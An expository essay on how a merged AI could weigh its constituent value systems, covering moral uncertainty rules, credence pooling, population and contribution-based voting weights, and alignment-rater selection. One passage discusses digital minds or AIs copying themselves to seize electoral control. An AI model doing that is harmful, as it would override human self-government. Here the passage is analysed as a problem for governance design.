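The main rival to the parliament is maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. The rule uses the weighted sum from the last section, with choiceworthiness in place of utility and credences as the weights. A theory with a small credence can therefore determine the choice if it assigns large enough scores.

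MacAskill and colleagues argue that it sometimes should. In their central case, Susan must decide how to use a medicine and has equal credence in two views about whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters.

| Option | If chimpanzee welfare has no moral value | If it has significant value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Permissible | Extremely wrong |
| B | Slightly wrong | Slightly wrong |
| C | Extremely wrong | Permissible |

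Susan is certain that B is slightly wrong, so she would not choose it by following her most credible theory or by picking the option most likely to be permissible. Yet B seems the sensible choice, because A and C each have an even chance of being extremely wrong. If a slight wrong scores −1 and an extreme wrong scores −100, B has an expected score of −1, while A and C each have an expected score of −50.

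They also argue that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way as uncertainty about facts. Sophie is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about which attributes make something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might have reason to go to great lengths to find out which kind she had before ordering lunch, which seems bizarre. Even if moral truths, unlike facts about the weather, could not have been otherwise, they would not need a separate rule. The thousandth digit of pi could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

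The trouble is fanaticism, in which a theory that the agent barely believes determines the decision because it implies enormous stakes. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, compares two choices. In the first, a donor can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, the donor can either save one life for certain or convert somebody for certain to a religion. The donor thinks the religion has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and if it is true, a saved soul is worth a billion lives. Maximising expected choiceworthiness values the long shot at 1,000 lives in both cases. Plant thinks it reasonable to take the first gamble and a mistake to take the second, which would mean that uncertainty about outcomes differs from uncertainty about which theory is true.

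MacAskill and colleagues propose a way to handle theories that seem to make one duty infinitely important. In their example, Doug could save ten lives by lying, and has 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lies. If the ban and utilitarianism agree about the value of a life, the ban makes a lie infinitely bad and Doug must stay silent. But if they agree about the badness of a lie, the ban makes saving lives almost worthless. They argue that Doug should divide his credence between these two ways of matching the scales, and should lie as long as he has at least one ninety-ninth as much credence in the second way as he has in the ban. This makes the answer depend on how somebody matches the scales. One person can settle that by reflection, but parties with opposed interests would have strong reason to dispute it.

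In the parliament, a theory with 1 percent credence has one delegate, however terrible lying is under that theory. Stakes still matter within a theory, since its delegates can concede issues they consider minor to win ones they consider important. Newberry and Ord acknowledge a drawback, citing a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any way of handling uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of huge payoffs, excessively timid about them, or inconsistent from one choice to the next. The parliament avoids recklessness but is inconsistent.

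Bargaining without votes resists fanaticism less reliably. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash product can select the favourite option of a theory with very low credence if the disagreement point is bad enough for the opposing theory. Suppose theory 1 has 99 percent credence, would lose 1 unit by accepting theory 2's favourite option instead of its own, and would lose another 200 if bargaining failed. Theory 2 would gain 1 unit from its favourite option, and would be no worse off if bargaining failed than under theory 1's favourite. By their formula, the Nash product selects theory 2's favourite outright, because theory 1 would lose so much if bargaining failed. Under proportional chances, that option would have a 1 percent chance of being chosen.

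The case for counting stakes is strong for a single agent, who has no motive to deceive herself about how bad an extreme wrong would be. In a merger, the parties would declare their own stakes and would gain by exaggerating them. A rule that ignores declared stakes removes that incentive.

### Shares as budgets

A share can also be a budget instead of a block of votes. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) begin *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* with the example of Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours soup kitchens near her home. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. They note that some large philanthropists already seem to give away billions of dollars this way, although no existing theory of moral uncertainty supports the practice.

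Maximising expected choiceworthiness doesn't divide resources in proportion to credence. Suppose Jane has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours deworming and 40 percent in one that favours soup kitchens. Each theory assigns 5 points to each percent of her budget that goes to its own cause and 1 point to each percent that goes to the other. If d percent goes to deworming, the expected score is 260 + 0.8d, which is highest when deworming gets everything and the soup kitchens get nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues think this kind of answer suits a choice between gambles. Under moral uncertainty, they find it more attractive to look for a good compromise between theories that may share no common scale.

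The Moral Marketplace Theory treats each moral theory as owning a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. Owners may spend their shares as they like, and they make a deal only if both sides gain, so the disagreement point is the proportional division itself. This arrangement also limits how demanding morality can be. Plant considers someone with 10 percent credence in the philosopher Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away much of what they have. That person would give away about a tenth, or perhaps a little more, whereas the rival rule favors giving away nearly everything.

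Proportional division runs into trouble when the theories' projects interfere with one another. In another case, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which wants more happy people to exist, and in anti-natalism, which holds that creating people harms them. If half of her money goes to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the two cancel out. Let f, c and m be the fractions she spends on fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest scores of

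10f − 10c + 3m for total utilitarianism

−10f + 10c + 3m for anti-natalism

The proportional split scores 0 for both owners, while spending everything on nets scores 3 for both, so they agree to fund only nets. That deal depends on equal credences. At 70 to 30, the proportional split scores 4 for total utilitarianism, more than the 3 from nets alone, so there would be no agreement to spend everything on nets. Both owners would still gain by redirecting the money that would have cancelled out. With these scores, maximizing the equal-exponent Nash product puts about 34 percent into fertility and 66 percent into nets.

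In other decisions, there is nothing to divide. In one example, twenty canaries are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and ten giraffes in another. The agent has equal credence in Singer's view, which gives the two species the same moral status, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's life counts a quarter as much as a giraffe's.

| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
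| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft, so that some of each survive | 16 | 8 |
| Divide the bricks between the shafts | 0 | 0 |

If the bricks are divided in proportion to credence, every animal dies. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead propose a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence, and they let the theories make contracts before the draw. The draw has an expected score of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft scores higher on both views, with a certain 16 on Singer's, so the theories can contract to do that. This contract is also fragile, because if credence in Singer's view rises above 60 percent, the draw's expected score on that view exceeds 16 and the theory no longer has a reason to accept the contract.

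Sometimes the theories have nothing to trade. Suppose an agent could save two strangers by pushing a man, George, in front of a trolley, and has 10 percent credence in a theory that requires this and 90 percent in one that forbids it. A lottery with tickets allotted by credence would give George a 10 percent chance of being killed. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to choose the option that the lottery would most probably have selected. That spares George, but a theory with a 10 percent share then never prevails in a conflict of this kind.

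Budgets would suit a merged AI's decisions about computing time, money or territory. A value system with a 30 percent share would control 30 percent of the resource, and a rival with a majority could not take it away. Indivisible decisions would still need votes or draws. The number of decisions bargained over together also matters, as Jenny's two choices in the last section showed. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an agent bargain over whatever plans it can decide on now. People can't decide now on a plan for the rest of their lives, but an AI able to form much longer plans could strike much larger bargains.

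### Whose credence?

Jane and Kira each have one set of credences to consult, but in a merger each party has its own set and strongly favours its own view. Somebody must therefore pool these sets into a common one.

Linear pooling takes a weighted average. If p1 and p2 are two parties' credences in value system A, and w1 and w2 are weights that add up to 1,

pooled credence = w1p1 + w2p2

Logarithmic pooling works with odds, which are p / (1 − p), and takes a weighted geometric average:

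pooled odds = (odds of party 1)^w1 × (odds of party 2)^w2

Suppose party 1 reports a credence of 0.99 in A and party 2, who is undecided, reports 0.5. With equal weights, the linear pool is (0.99 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.75. The parties' odds on A are 99 and 1. The geometric average of these odds is the square root of 99, or about 9.95, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.91. In a parliament of 100 seats, A would get about 16 more seats with the geometric average than with the linear pool.

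Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether the parties pool their credences before or after updating on new evidence, as long as they see the same evidence, agree on how strongly it bears on each theory and update by Bayes' rule. Linear pooling generally lacks this advantage, but logarithmic pooling is far more sensitive to extreme reports.

| Party 1's reported credence in A | Linear pool with a report of 0.5 | Logarithmic pool with a report of 0.5 |
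|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.9999 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

If party 1's honest credence is 0.9, overstating it gains at most five seats under linear pooling but almost 25 under logarithmic pooling, where a report of exactly 1 would give A every seat. With more than two value systems, the logarithmic formula multiplies the reports for each system and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a single report of zero eliminates a system.

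Under both formulas, a party that reports its credences honestly can lose seats to one that exaggerates. Suppose party 1 has a credence of 0.9 in A and party 2 has 0.9 in its rival, B. If both report truthfully, each value system gets half the seats. If party 2 raises its report to 0.99, A's share falls to about 46 percent under linear pooling and to about 23 percent under logarithmic pooling. Party 1 can restore the balance only by exaggerating as much. False confidence is hard to penalise because no later event shows which moral theory was correct, whereas a weather forecaster's predictions can be checked against the weather.

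When every party reports near certainty in its own value system, the linear pool gives each system a share almost equal to the combined weight of the parties who favour it. Shares are then divided by population if the weights reflect numbers of people, or by contribution if they reflect investment. Using the pool therefore still requires choosing a basis for the division when setting the parties' weights.

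The designers could instead use their own credences, or those of a panel that all sides trusted, and the arithmetic would again describe somebody's actual uncertainty. But each party would have to accept that its values might be mistaken and that the panel was competent to judge them. Many people could accept this about a moral theory they find attractive. An AI built to make paperclips, however, would not be claiming that paperclips are morally correct, so the panel would have no claim to assign a credence to.

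### Credences that vary with the context

All of this assumes that each theory has a single credence, which changes only when new evidence arrives. Szabo and Modgil propose that a theory's credence should also depend on the circumstances of each decision and on which action the theory is assessing. Their example is the firefighting robot described earlier, with the patient in the right-hand room and the insulin in the left.

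Formally, a contextual feature g assigns every pair of an action and a theory a number that is greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The number is low where circumstances make the theory's verdict on that action unreliable. One of their two adjustment rules multiplies a theory's initial credence by all the relevant features:

adjusted credence in theory t for action a = α × g1(a, t) × g2(a, t) × ... × initial credence in t

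where α rescales the results so that the credences for each action add up to 1. The robot starts with 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rule-based theory. It cannot forecast the blockade well, so for the left room utilitarianism gets a feature of 0.1. The products are 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87. Both theories are reliable about the right room, so its credences remain 0.6 and 0.4. The other adjustment rule takes the smallest of the features and the initial credence instead of multiplying them, and gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room.

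Limited computing power is only one feature of a situation that could affect credence. Szabo and Modgil would also lower credence in rule-based theories in situations the rules did not anticipate, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned. They don't claim that agents ought to use either of their formulas, which are meant to start discussion of the subject.

Under these formulas, an AI can reject an option that ranks highest under every one of its theories. In a second version of the example, the robot has an even weaker computer. Its theories are act utilitarianism, which requires calculating the consequences of each act, and two-level utilitarianism, which requires following rules where they exist and calculating consequences elsewhere. A rule about saving lives applies to the patient but not to the insulin.

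| | Left room: score | Left room: adjusted credence | Right room: score | Right room: adjusted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.20 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories favour the left room, but the robot goes right, because the theory that gives higher scores counts for more when the robot assesses the right room. Szabo and Modgil compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it isn't really a defect. The comparison explains how the reversal happens, but it would hardly satisfy the parties to a merger, who would see their joint AI overrule a unanimous vote.

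Fixed seats rule out such a reversal in a straight vote between the two rooms, but they are hard to reconcile with the proposal. A parliament needs one number of delegates for a motion, and in the first version of the example utilitarianism would have 13 seats when the delegates considered the left room and 60 when they considered the right. A merged AI could keep its seats fixed and have the delegates allow for poor forecasts in their scores. A utilitarian who doubts a prediction about the blockade has reason to value the insulin less, without giving up any say over what matters.

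If designers let context change the seats, the description of the context would matter more than the initial credences. Szabo and Modgil prove that under either of their formulas, the right set of features can turn any starting credences into any others, as long as no theory has a credence of exactly 0 or 1. Whoever rated the reliability of each theory could therefore produce almost any division of seats, and a different one for each action under consideration.

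## Shares set by population

Setting shares by population requires no judgement about which values are correct or how much to trust a theory in a given situation. Anyone who accepts the census can work out the shares, which were 10, 30 and 60 percent for value systems A, B and C in the earlier example.

### The case for counting heads

The moral argument for a head count is that everyone has an equal claim to be heard. *Artificial Persons* (2026) discusses a version from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people have claims on their society because they can form, revise and take responsibility for their own idea of a good life. Wanting something more intensely does not strengthen a person's claim. In a merger, then, a value system with six times as many adherents brings six times as many claims. *Artificial Persons* argues that an AI without feelings could have the same standing if it can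 reflect on its goals and revise them, so a head count might have to include AIs.

There is also a practical argument. Barberà and Jackson (2006) point out in *On the Weights of Nations* that if groups of different sizes have one vote each, small groups can impose decisions that most people oppose. A and B, with 40 million people between them, could outvote C, which has 60 million.

Neither argument shows that shares should be proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson looked for the voting rule that maximizes expected total utility, counting everyone's utility equally, and found that the best weights are often not proportional.

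### Weight as expected surplus

Barberà and Jackson study a union of countries, each with one representative who votes for or against a change. The same analysis applies to value systems with one delegate each. A delegate casts the same yes vote whether their group is split 51 to 49 or unanimous, so the weights should reflect how much support a yes from each group usually represents.

Let u be what a person gains if a motion passes, with a negative number for a loss. Ideally the AI would pass a motion whenever the sum of everyone's u is positive. It sees only the delegates' votes, so the best it can do is estimate the sum from them. If preferences in one group are independent of those in another, the estimate has one term per group:

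expected sum = (group 1's expected sum, given its vote) + (group 2's expected sum, given its vote) + ...

The term is normally positive for a group that votes yes and negative for one that votes no. If yes and no votes are equally informative, the size of the term is the group's efficient weight, and a motion should pass when the weights in favour exceed the weights against. This makes the best possible choice for every combination of votes, so no other rule that uses only the votes can do better on average. When everyone has the same amount at stake,

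efficient weight = expected number of members who favour the side their delegate votes for − expected number who oppose it

If 62 percent of a group typically agree with its vote and 38 percent disagree, its weight is 24 percent of its population.

The full formula also gives more weight to groups whose members have more at stake. Barberà and Jackson set every stake to 1 in their applications, partly to treat people equally. If opponents typically lose g times as much as supporters gain, the weights stay the same, but a motion should need g/(g + 1) of the total weight to pass, which is two-thirds when g is 2. Designers could therefore require larger majorities for dangerous motions without renegotiating the shares.

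### Three groups of 1, 1 and 3

Suppose three groups have 1, 1 and 3 members. Each person is equally likely to favour or oppose a motion, independently of everyone else, and gets 1 if their side wins and −1 if it loses.

A group of one always has a surplus of 1. The group of three is unanimous a quarter of the time, with a surplus of 3, and otherwise splits two to one, with a surplus of 1. Its expected surplus is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5.

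| | Weights | Votes needed to win | Total expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1, 1, 3 | The large group alone | 1.5 |
| Efficient | 1, 1, 1.5 | Any two groups | 1.75 |

With proportional weights, the group of three decides everything. Its members expect a total of 1.5, and the other two people expect 0 because the result has no connection to what they want. With efficient weights, the threshold is 1.75, half the total, so any two groups can pass a motion. Each group wins three-quarters of the time, since it loses only when both of the others oppose it. On average, each group gets half of its surplus, so the three groups together expect (1 + 1 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.75.

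A direct vote by all five people would give 1.875, which is higher than even the best weights achieve. Of the 32 possible patterns of opinion, proportional weights produce an outcome the majority opposes in six, and efficient weights do so in two.

However, efficient weights do not treat people equally. In this example, each person in a group of one expects twice as much as each person in the group of three. If the large group grows to five, its weight rises to 1.875 and any two groups can still win. At seven, its weight is about 2.19, more than the other two combined, so it decides everything and the people in the small groups expect nothing. A small party may then have no reason to join, even though the rule was chosen out of equal concern for everyone.

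### Square roots and blocks

The efficient weight depends on how much the members of a group agree. Barberà and Jackson's block model divides each group into equal blocks. People in the same block always agree, while each block is equally likely to take either side, independently of the others. For a group with N blocks of p people each, when N is large,

efficient weight ≈ p × √(2N/π)

If blocks are the same size everywhere, a larger group has more of them, and its weight grows with the square root of its population. With blocks of one million people, Germany's 83 blocks give it a weight of 7.3, and France's 59 give it 6.2. If every group instead has the same number of blocks, a larger group has larger blocks, and weights are proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson found that the European Union's weights under the Nice Treaty roughly fit the square-root pattern, while the weights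 proposed in a later draft constitution were proportional to population.

Lionel Penrose had proposed square-root weights in 1946 for a different reason. He wanted every citizen to have the same chance of casting a decisive vote, whatever the size of their country. If N people vote independently and at random, a given voter's chance of deciding the group's position is about √(2/(πN)), which halves when the population quadruples. To make up for this, the group's own voting power, measured by the Banzhaf index, must double.

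For the three value systems, the two patterns lead to very different parliaments.

| Value system | Population | Proportional share | Square-root share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 10% | 19.3% |
| B | 30 million | 30% | 33.4% |
| C | 60 million | 60% | 47.3% |

Under majority rule, square-root shares would end C's complete control, because any two value systems could outvote the third.

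The pattern that suits a merged AI depends on what its groups are. Proportional shares suit the adherents of a single moral doctrine, who agree about values almost by definition, while the many disagreeing camps within a nation favour shares closer to the square root of population. Barberà and Jackson expect real countries to fall somewhere in between, because small countries probably have more than one camp but fewer than large countries do.

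Parties would also have reasons to misrepresent themselves. Agreement raises a group's weight, so a party could gain by hiding or suppressing dissent. The square-root rule, unlike proportional shares, also rewards splitting into smaller groups. If 10,000 people with independent views register as one group, they get a weight of about 80. If they register as ten groups of 1,000, each group gets about 25, for a total of about 252. By agreeing to vote together, the ten groups could roughly triple their influence.

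The surplus formula also relies on the assumption that one group's vote is not evidence about what people in another group want. If it is, the best rule is no longer a simple weighted vote. Two varieties of utilitarianism would probably break this assumption, since they tend to vote together.

### Populations that can copy themselves

The weight given to agreement matters much more when minds are software and can be copied. Ten thousand people with independent views count as 10,000 blocks of one person and get a weight of about 80, while 10,000 identical copies of one mind count as a single block and get a weight of 10,000. A group of people with independent views would need about 157 million members to match the copies.

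The formula is working as intended here. A group of 10,000 independent voters typically splits about 5,040 to 4,960, so satisfying the majority pleases only about 80 more people than it disappoints. When all the copies want the same thing, satisfying them pleases all 10,000. But a party can now choose the size of its own population, and under this rule it can gain weight by making copies. The same is true of proportional shares, though they would at least give the 10,000 independent people the same weight as the copies.

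Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect copying to put severe pressure on democratic principles. With enough hardware, the population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as the human population does in centuries. If each mind had a vote, those that reproduced fastest would gain control of the government, and with it taxes, transfers and property rights. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, in Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018), calls this problem the "Copy or Vote Paradox", in which an AI could claim both the right to reproduce and the right to vote, then copy itself as often as it liked. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

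Shulman and Bostrom test whether a restriction is unfair to machines by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If parents could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would surely limit how often they did so. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most clones. The test makes a good case for some restriction on copying, but it does not show which restriction to choose.

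### Counting distinct views

One possible restriction is to give identical copies a single vote between them. This makes sense if votes are evidence about the right answer, because a second copy adds no new evidence.

Counting identical copies as one person makes less sense if votes protect people's interests. *Replication Ethics* (2017) asks whether emulating one human many times in software is as worthwhile as emulating many different humans. If it is, making copies is more efficient, because they all need only one brain scan. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. On that view, a parliament that counts 10,000 copies as one person gives them one ten-thousandth of the protection it gives 10,000 different people.

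Someone would also have to decide when a copy had become a different person. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulated minds, a commenter suggests withholding the vote from copies until they have diverged from the original, much as children can't vote until they are 18. Others reply that any required percentage of divergence would be easy to game, and that developers could design minds that did not diverge. A copy could also diverge in ways that don't affect how it votes, such as in its taste in music.

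A test of political views would be harder to evade but worse in principle. Another commenter compares a government that dictates how new voters must differ from their parents to one that abolishes voting and sets policy itself. The test could also reduce the voting power of ordinary people. If only distinct views counted, the 60 million adherents of C might have a single vote. Designers could discount only the agreement that comes from copying, but children also get much of their politics from their parents. A fixed waiting period is more defensible because it would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards.

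### Freezing the count

The total number of votes could instead stay fixed. Under another proposal in *Ideas wanted*, everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and anyone who makes a copy or has a child shares it with the newcomer. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. If a mind made nine copies, each of the ten minds would have a tenth of a vote. Copying would not increase their combined vote, and nobody would have to measure how similar the copies were.

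*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) imagines a "fission-fusion monster", a humanlike mind that can divide into a thousand duplicates and merge again at will. If every duplicate had a full vote, the monster could divide just to win an election. But if the duplicates shared one vote, those that wanted to stay independent would be underrepresented. They might regain their influence by merging back, but for a separate individual that could resemble a death sentence.

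The same rule would be unfair to human families. A couple with four children would have to split two votes six ways, leaving each family member with a third of a vote, while each member of a childless couple kept a full vote. After a few generations, the shares would reflect the population at the time of the merger more than the people then alive. A party that expected a count would also have reason to make copies beforehand, so it would be better to use a census from before anyone knew about the merger.

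### Charging for copies

A government could let each mind keep its vote but make new minds expensive or scarce. Shulman and Bostrom mention having prospective parents post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or having the government issue a limited number of permits to reproduce.

A bond based on living costs would protect the welfare system better than it would protect elections, because digital minds may be very cheap to support, which would make the bond small. Value system A would need just over 80 million new adherents to outnumber B and C combined. If the bond were $100 per mind, A's supporters could buy an absolute majority for about $8 billion. A much larger bond would discourage this, but only the richest parties could then buy votes, so the shares would increasingly reflect wealth.

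Speed raises a similar problem. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* asks whether a mind running ten times as fast as others should have ten times the voting power, since it would experience a four-year government as lasting forty years. Another replies that if minds can buy speed, weighting votes by speed roughly means more power for the rich.

Permits avoid an auction, but whoever distributes them determines the future shares. Permits would also be hard to enforce fairly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies made by illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power, to remove the incentive to make them. This would punish the copies for what their maker did. One participant in *Ideas wanted* foresees either a huge majority of copies without votes or a brutal campaign against an underworld of illegal copies. Another proposes transferring the maker's rights to an illegal copy,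 but if there were 100 copies, each might get only a hundredth of a vote and too little property to live on.

Having copies share a fixed vote seems the best of these rules for a merged AI, at least at first. It removes the gain from copying without putting a price on votes or inspecting anyone's opinions. It becomes less fair as the copies become more different, so it would need a slow, predictable way to give established newcomers their own votes.

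Designers could also reduce how much depends on the count. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently, and giving 99.99 percent to the digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. On a total utilitarian view, the uneven split is almost as good as the best option. For humans, it may also be more than 90 percent as good as receiving everything, because the economy would be so much larger. But a majority could later vote to take the remaining 0.01 percent. As a safeguard, they consider a supermajority of digital minds built to uphold the arrangement, but ask whether engineering those minds' consent would be wrong.

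### Whom alignment researchers count

Developers already face a simpler version of this problem when they train language models on human judgements, which often come from whoever is easy to recruit. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) chose raters by sortition, the kind of lottery used to form citizens' assemblies. From an existing pool, they drew a panel of 145 people that approximately matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained one set of models on the panel's judgements alone and another on every rater's judgements, weighting each rater by the probability of being drawn for a panel.

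The models' behaviour was then compared with a 75-clause constitution based on the views of a representative US panel. Under all six methods of combining the comparisons, the models trained on the panel ranked first, and the reweighted models beat those trained on the full pool without weights. The effect was larger in larger models. Matching demographics is still an indirect way to match values, and here the panel meant to represent Americans included people from other countries.

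Sana and colleagues also divided each rater's influence by the number of comparisons they supplied, so nobody gained weight by answering more questions. The quotas would also partly protect against copying. Ten thousand copies of a young graduate could crowd other young graduates out of the panel, but could not increase the number of seats for young people or for graduates.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses people's preferences instead of their demographics. Its method estimates how many people hold each kind of preference from their choices between pairs of options, then makes the AI's policy proportional to those numbers. It also limits how far groups can manipulate the result.

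### A jury that changes over time

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) lets simulated people vote on each answer. The system first learns a small set of dimensions that describe how people's preferences differ. It represents each person as a list of weights on those dimensions, which it can fit from a few comparisons. For each question, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of these simulated people ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

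Freedman tested the idea on invented populations from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, described by how much weight they put on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The 16th-century population was 75 percent traditionalist and 25 percent reformist. The reconstructed jurors ranked pairs of answers the same way as the originals 91 percent of the time for the 16th century, 86 percent for the 20th and 90 percent for the 21st. Freedman then drew juries of 30 people, 200 times for each setting. Some juries came from a single century, and mixed juries had equal numbers from all three.

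The main voting rule was instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes. Freedman chose it because adding a near-duplicate of an answer does not change the result, and language models often write several similar answers. The alternatives were plurality, which counts only first choices; the Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking; and Copeland's method, which picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests.

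When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent choice in seven of nine cases. With a mixed jury, this was true for only one question out of three. On whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, instant runoff most often chose an answer opposing equal rights on religious grounds, in 67 percent of the draws. Copeland's method most often chose an answer in favour of extending the vote to women who had worked for the war effort, in 66 percent. Both rules used jurors from the same populations in the same proportions, so the result depended on the voting rule as well as on who was counted.

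The mixed jury also gives each century ten seats, regardless of how many people lived in it. This is closer to one vote per country than to one vote per person. Freedman calls the experiment a proof of concept, and some of its results are hard to believe as a record of what people thought. For example, under all four rules, the 20th-century jury most often chose an answer in favor of magistrates rooting out witchcraft.

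To keep the jury current, Freedman proposes a sliding window. In each period, the system recruits the same number of new people, fits their weights, and drops anyone who joined too long ago. Freedman proves a limit on how far the jury's values can be from the population's:

distance ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (k − 1)d/2

where k is the number of periods in the window and d is the most that the population's values can shift in one period. If k is 5 and d is 0.1, the last term is 0.2. Keeping only the newest recruits would reduce it to zero, but the jury would then be a fifth of the size and would represent the population less accurately. The best window balances the two errors.

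The underlying dimensions stay fixed, so the jury could not fully represent a new moral concern that they do not capture. Instant runoff protects only against duplicate answers, so if one mind entered the recruitment pool 10,000 times, a random draw could still fill the jury with its copies.

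## Shares set by contribution and by bargaining power

Unlike a census, setting shares by contribution gives more say to the parties that bring more to the merger. Otherwise, a party that supplied most of the computing power and another that supplied most of the data might both refuse to join if a third that supplied neither could outvote them.

### Measuring a contribution

Contributions are hard to separate when parties work better together than apart. Suppose A, B and C can produce 30, 20 and 10 units of output alone. As pairs, A and B can produce 70, A and C 50, and B and C 40. All three together can produce 100. Dividing the 100 in proportion to solo output would ignore how much each party adds to the others' work. Giving each party what the group would lose if it left would take 60 for A, 50 for B and 30 for C, a total of 140, which is 40 more than the group produces.

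The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1951. If the parties join one at a time, each can be credited with the rise in output when it joins. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

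| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 45 | 35 | 20 |

With shares of 45, 35 and 20, no party or pair of parties gains by leaving. A and B together get 80 and could make only 70 on their own. A and C get 65 and could make 50, while B and C get 55 and could make 40. Game theorists call the set of divisions with this property the core.

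The Shapley value is the only division rule that distributes the whole output, gives interchangeable parties equal shares, gives nothing to a party that never adds anything, and gives each party the same total whether the parties divide two projects separately or together.

A merger that divides its output by Shapley value can still break up. Suppose A owns the only copy of a design, and B and C each own an equally good factory. A can make 60 units with either factory, a second factory adds nothing, and nobody can make anything without A. The Shapley values are 40, 10 and 10. A and B would get 50 between them, so they would do better to drop C and divide the 60. The only division in the core gives everything to A, because B and C can always undercut each other.

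A party can also gain by dividing itself. If three parties are all indispensable to a project worth 90, each has a Shapley value of 30. If one of them registers as two halves, both indispensable, each of the four parties has a value of 22.5, and the two halves together get 45.

Allocating votes in proportion to these values does not guarantee proportional power. With 45, 35 and 20 seats, all three parties have the same Banzhaf index under majority rule. If equal power led to equal payoffs, A and B would get about 67 between them, so they would leave to make 70 on their own. Separate budgets or proportional chances voting would keep payoffs closer to contributions.

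### Votes in proportion to use

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and manage a global network of communications satellites. Members contributed capital, paid for the service they used, and had votes in proportion to their use.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat allocated votes by estimated use. The founders based their estimates on international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes. Domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, and the American total included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A limit on the votes available to new members ensured that the American share could not fall below 50.5 percent.

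The United States could not make fourteen kinds of important decision alone, because they needed another 12.5 percent of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, and the votes of those three countries were then enough. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

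A permanent treaty replaced these interim terms in 1973. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), each member's investment share matched its percentage of all use of the system, with a small minimum for members that used it little or not at all. Intelsat recalculated the shares every year from members' recent payments for use. Members whose shares rose gained influence but had to compensate those whose shares fell.

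The treaty limited how far use determined votes. It counted international traffic and domestic traffic that crossed seas, foreign territory or exceptional natural barriers, but not ordinary domestic traffic. No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. If one governor were entitled to 50 percent on a board of 21, each of the other 20 would gain half a percentage point.

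To pass, a substantive motion needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. A member with 40 percent of the votes could therefore prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three allies to block the motion entirely. The treaty also created an assembly in which each state had one vote. The assembly considered general policy and decided on amendments to the treaty.

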